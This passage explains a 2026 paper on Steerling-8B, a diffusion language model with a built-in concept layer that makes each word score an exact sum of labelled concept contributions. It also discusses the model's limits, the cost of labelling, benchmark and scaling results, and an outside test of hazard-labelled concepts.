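Some researchers would rather change how developers train models than improve the tools for inspecting them afterwards. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue that explanations of ordinary models are unreliable because nothing in training makes the explanation match the model's computation. Their team at the company Guide Labs built Steerling-8B, the diffusion language model that Basu and colleagues tried in their medical study. It learns by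 filling in hidden words in a text instead of always predicting the next one.

Most of Steerling-8B is a transformer. Just before the step that scores the possible words, the team inserted a layer that splits the activation into labelled concepts, an unlabelled part for whatever the labels don't cover, and a remainder. The score of each word is exactly the sum of their contributions. For the Dallas prompt, the score of "Austin" might be

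2.0 (Texas) + 1.2 (capital cities) + 0.5 (unlabelled) + 0.3 (remainder) = 4.0

Texas contributes half of the score, so removing it would lower the score to 2.0. A sparse autoencoder can only approximate a breakdown like this. In Steerling-8B, the breakdown is part of the model, so there is no separate replacement that could differ from the model.

However, the sum is exact only for the step from the concepts to the output. The transformer before the concepts determines how strongly each one is active, and it can be as hard to understand as any other transformer. A user could learn that "Texas" raised the score of "Austin" without learning how the model got from Dallas to Texas.

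Creating the labels also took a lot of work. No suitable list of concepts existed, so Madsen and colleagues extracted hundreds of millions of tags from millions of documents and merged them into just over 33,000 concepts. They then trained another model to label more than a trillion tokens of text. The concept layer adds about 4% to the number of parameters, and they expect this share to fall below 1% in the largest models.

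The interpretable design seems to reduce performance only moderately. Steerling-8B's average benchmark result is within about 10% of those of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power in training. That comparison mixes the effect of the design with the effect of less training. To separate them, the team trained models with and without the concept layer over a thousandfold range of computing power. The layer made the models slightly less efficient, but the loss didn't grow with scale, and larger models predicted the labelled concepts more accurately. The leading commercial models use far more computing power than Steerling-8B did, so applying these results to them is an extrapolation. The method also requires training a new model, so it can't help someone check a claim about an existing one such as Claude.

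An exact breakdown doesn't guarantee that a concept's label describes its effect, and outsiders have already tested whether it does. Basu and colleagues found that adjusting the concepts labelled as hazards worked no better than turning off concepts at random.
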